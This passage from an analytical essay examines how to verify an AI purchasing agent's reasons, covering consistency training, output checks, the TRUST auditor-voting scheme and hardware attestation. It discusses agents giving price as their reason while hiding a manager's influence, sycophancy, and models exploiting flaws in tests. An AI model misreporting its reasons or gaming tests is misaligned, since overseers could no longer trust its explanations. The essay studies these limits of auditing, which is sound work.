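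Readers can also misunderstand a formal text. Suppose the agent writes "reliability_B = 0.9" and the program uses that number. The number affected the order, but the name "reliability" is only a label. The agent may have chosen 0.9 because of B's delivery record or because of the manager. Many business decisions involve such judgements, and translating them into a program leaves the choice of numbers unexplained.

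When the reasoning is in ordinary language, a second model could read it without seeing the prompt and give the answer. The developer would first have to remove the conclusion from the text, because otherwise the second model could copy "so I choose B", and the rest of the reasoning, such as a paragraph about price, might have no effect. Even then, the second model may respond to hints in the wording that a person wouldn't notice, or fill gaps in the argument with its own preferences.

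Formal notation alone doesn't provide this protection. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) describes prompting a model to define the variables in a question, translate the question into symbols, solve it step by step and state the answer. The same model does every step with the original question in its context. The steps may improve its accuracy and be easier to check, but the answer can still depend on something the symbols leave out.

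### Training stated reasons to match behaviour

Pres and colleagues propose to make the model itself more consistent. Ordinary training scores one response at a time, so it can't detect that an answer changes when the user mentions an opinion. They would compare responses to related prompts and add a score for consistency to the usual objective:

L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

Here θ is the model's weights, L measures how well the model does its ordinary task, φ is the consistency score and λ determines how much consistency counts. If the purchasing agent said it chose B for its price, training could include the same quotes with B's price raised above A's. If the agent still chose B, its consistency score would fall.

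This would discourage invented reasons but could miss omitted ones. The agent that added up three numbers would pass, because it switches to A when B loses its price advantage. Training would also have to compare prompts with and without the manager's line to catch its influence. Pres and colleagues describe a constraint of this kind for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It requires the answer to stay the same when only the user's preference changes. An agent that satisfied both constraints would give price as its reason and ignore the email.

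They acknowledge that choosing the right comparisons is difficult, but argue that judging whether two responses are consistent is easier than specifying the right response to every prompt. They also warn that a model might learn to avoid contradiction by being vague or overly cautious. If an agent always wrote "I weighed all the relevant factors", an auditor would struggle to find inconsistencies in its explanations but would learn nothing useful from them. Insisting on consistency might also make a model worse at tasks where the context should change the answer.

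Another risk is that consistency training makes a bad habit more uniform. Pres and colleagues cite experiments in which it increased sycophancy in models built to study the problem (Africa and Mani, 2026). They argue for a direction of research but don't present a model trained to give faithful reasons. An attestable audit could test a model trained this way.

### Checking the result instead of the reasons

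Sometimes the relying party doesn't need to know the model's reasons. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, regardless of how the model found the proof or what it wrote about its approach. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

Computer programs are harder to check because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. If a program passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from its normal use, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, since a program that failed more often would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. These tests don't protect against a program written to misbehave only on one rare input. Models can also learn to exploit flaws in the tests, as OpenAI's experiments showed.

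*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to argue that checking outputs is not enough. A model must calculate a score that helps doctors decide whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat needs a blood thinner. The patient gets one point for high blood pressure and one for diabetes, so the right score is 2. One chain of reasoning applies each rule correctly. Another confuses the patient's age with his weight and a blood value, skips a rule and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test, but also arrives at 2.

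The flawed reasoning would fail to add the point for high blood pressure when a patient's kidney test is normal. The example is therefore a good argument against approving a model because it got a few test cases right. It is a weaker argument against checking every result, because an ordinary program can calculate this score from the patient's data. A hospital could use one to catch each wrong score without reading the model's reasoning.

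The company could do the same if it had a rule that determined which supplier to choose, such as "the cheapest supplier that delivers on time". The auditor would then check the order against the quotes, and the agent's motives wouldn't matter. But if the rules allow either supplier, both orders pass. The auditor wants to know whether the agent tends to favour whichever supplier a manager likes, and can't tell from the order to B alone.

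A statement of intent leaves even less to check. Huang and colleagues propose a system for governing agents in which an agent that wants to transfer money or delete files first submits its intent and a justification, and auditors vote on the request. The auditors can judge whether a transfer fits the stated goal, but they have no result to inspect yet and can't tell whether the agent has a different goal that the transfer would also serve. The company can limit how much money the agent may transfer and check what it does afterwards, but neither step verifies the stated intent.

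### Auditors who vote on reasoning steps

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) described their voting system in an earlier paper, also called *TRUST*, as a way to audit whether reasoning is faithful, harmless and logically consistent. Language models divide a chain of thought into small steps and assign each step to programs, other models or people. No auditor sees the whole text, which protects the provider's methods. Auditors first submit a hash of their vote and reveal the vote later, so they can't copy one another. A blockchain, a shared public record that is hard to alter, stores the outcome. Auditors gain or lose money depending on whether their votes count as correct.

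On 200 chains of thought with labelled steps, TRUST was 72.4% accurate, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among models and 67.7% for the best single model. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes to simulate dishonest auditors, its accuracy fell to 63.4%, compared with 61.4% for majority voting. This 2-point difference is smaller than the variation the paper reports for TRUST's own results. In another test with 200 questions, TRUST scored 34.1%, while one single model scored 60.9% but strongly favoured its own reasoning. A trial with human auditors involved 15 doctoral students and 10 school mathematics problems. These results all come from experiments and simulations, not from a service in use.

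The paper claims a mathematical guarantee that decisions will be correct even if up to 30% of participants are malicious. The guarantee assumes that auditors make mistakes independently. If nine auditors are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is wrong only about 10% of the time, but this rises to 30% if they all make the same mistakes. The 2026 paper acknowledges this problem and suggests choosing auditors from different model families.

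That wouldn't help with the order to supplier B. All the auditors would read that B has the lower price, check it against the quotes and approve the step. None of them would see the activations or a second run without the email, so even honest and varied auditors would all miss the same thing.

The payments may not reward careful work either. In the paper's example, an auditor earns 6 for a correct vote and, for a wrong one, loses 8 with a probability of up to one half. At that maximum, an honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time earns an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 per step. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of steps are correct. If 80% are, an auditor who approves everything without reading it earns an average of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 4. Huang and colleagues propose to catch such auditors by planting steps with known errors. This works for arithmetic, but it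 is hard to plant a plausible reason known not to have caused a model's answer.

TRUST evaluates whether the written steps are sound, which can be useful for other purposes. It doesn't establish which model wrote the steps or whether they determined the answer, which are the two things the relying party needs to know.

### Execution traces tied to attestations

Chan and colleagues propose a system called Optimistic TEE-Rollups to address the execution question. A model runs on an attested GPU, and the hardware signs hashes of the query and the response together with a nonce. The user can accept the answer at once, but other participants may rerun the computation and challenge the result. In a dispute, the two sides compare the execution trace layer by layer until they find the first operation they disagree on, and a program on the blockchain or a trusted checker repeats that operation. The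 provider must also supply a zero-knowledge proof for a small random sample.

The trace doesn't include the model's reasons. The hardware also doesn't sign a hash of the weights, so the user has to rely on the measured program to load the right ones. The design also seems incomplete because a challenger would need the query to repeat the run, but the user encrypts it so that only the TEE can read it.

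The evidence comes from simulated H100 GPUs and a test copy of the Ethereum blockchain. Chan and colleagues claim 99% of the throughput of a centralised service, although they assume that the TEE alone slows the model by 15% to 20%. They estimate that a query costs $0.07 and a zero-knowledge proof about $45. Proving 1% of queries would add about $0.45 to the average cost of a query. Their procedure avoids most of this cost by selecting 1% of batches and proving one query from each. With 100 queries in a batch, that would prove only one query in 10,000.

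Companies make similar promises about commercial products. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison (2025) presented software from her company, EQTYLab, that she said adds proof of "governance, correctness, and computation" to a TEE for about 10% more computation. The 10% figure is the company's own. The software's certificates record which data and code a process used, where it ran and who ran it. She demonstrated the software on a medical imaging system. For the order to supplier B, such a certificate could show that the approved agent processed the quotes and the email. "Correctness" would mean that the process ran as recorded, so the certificate would be just as valid if the agent had chosen B to please the manager.
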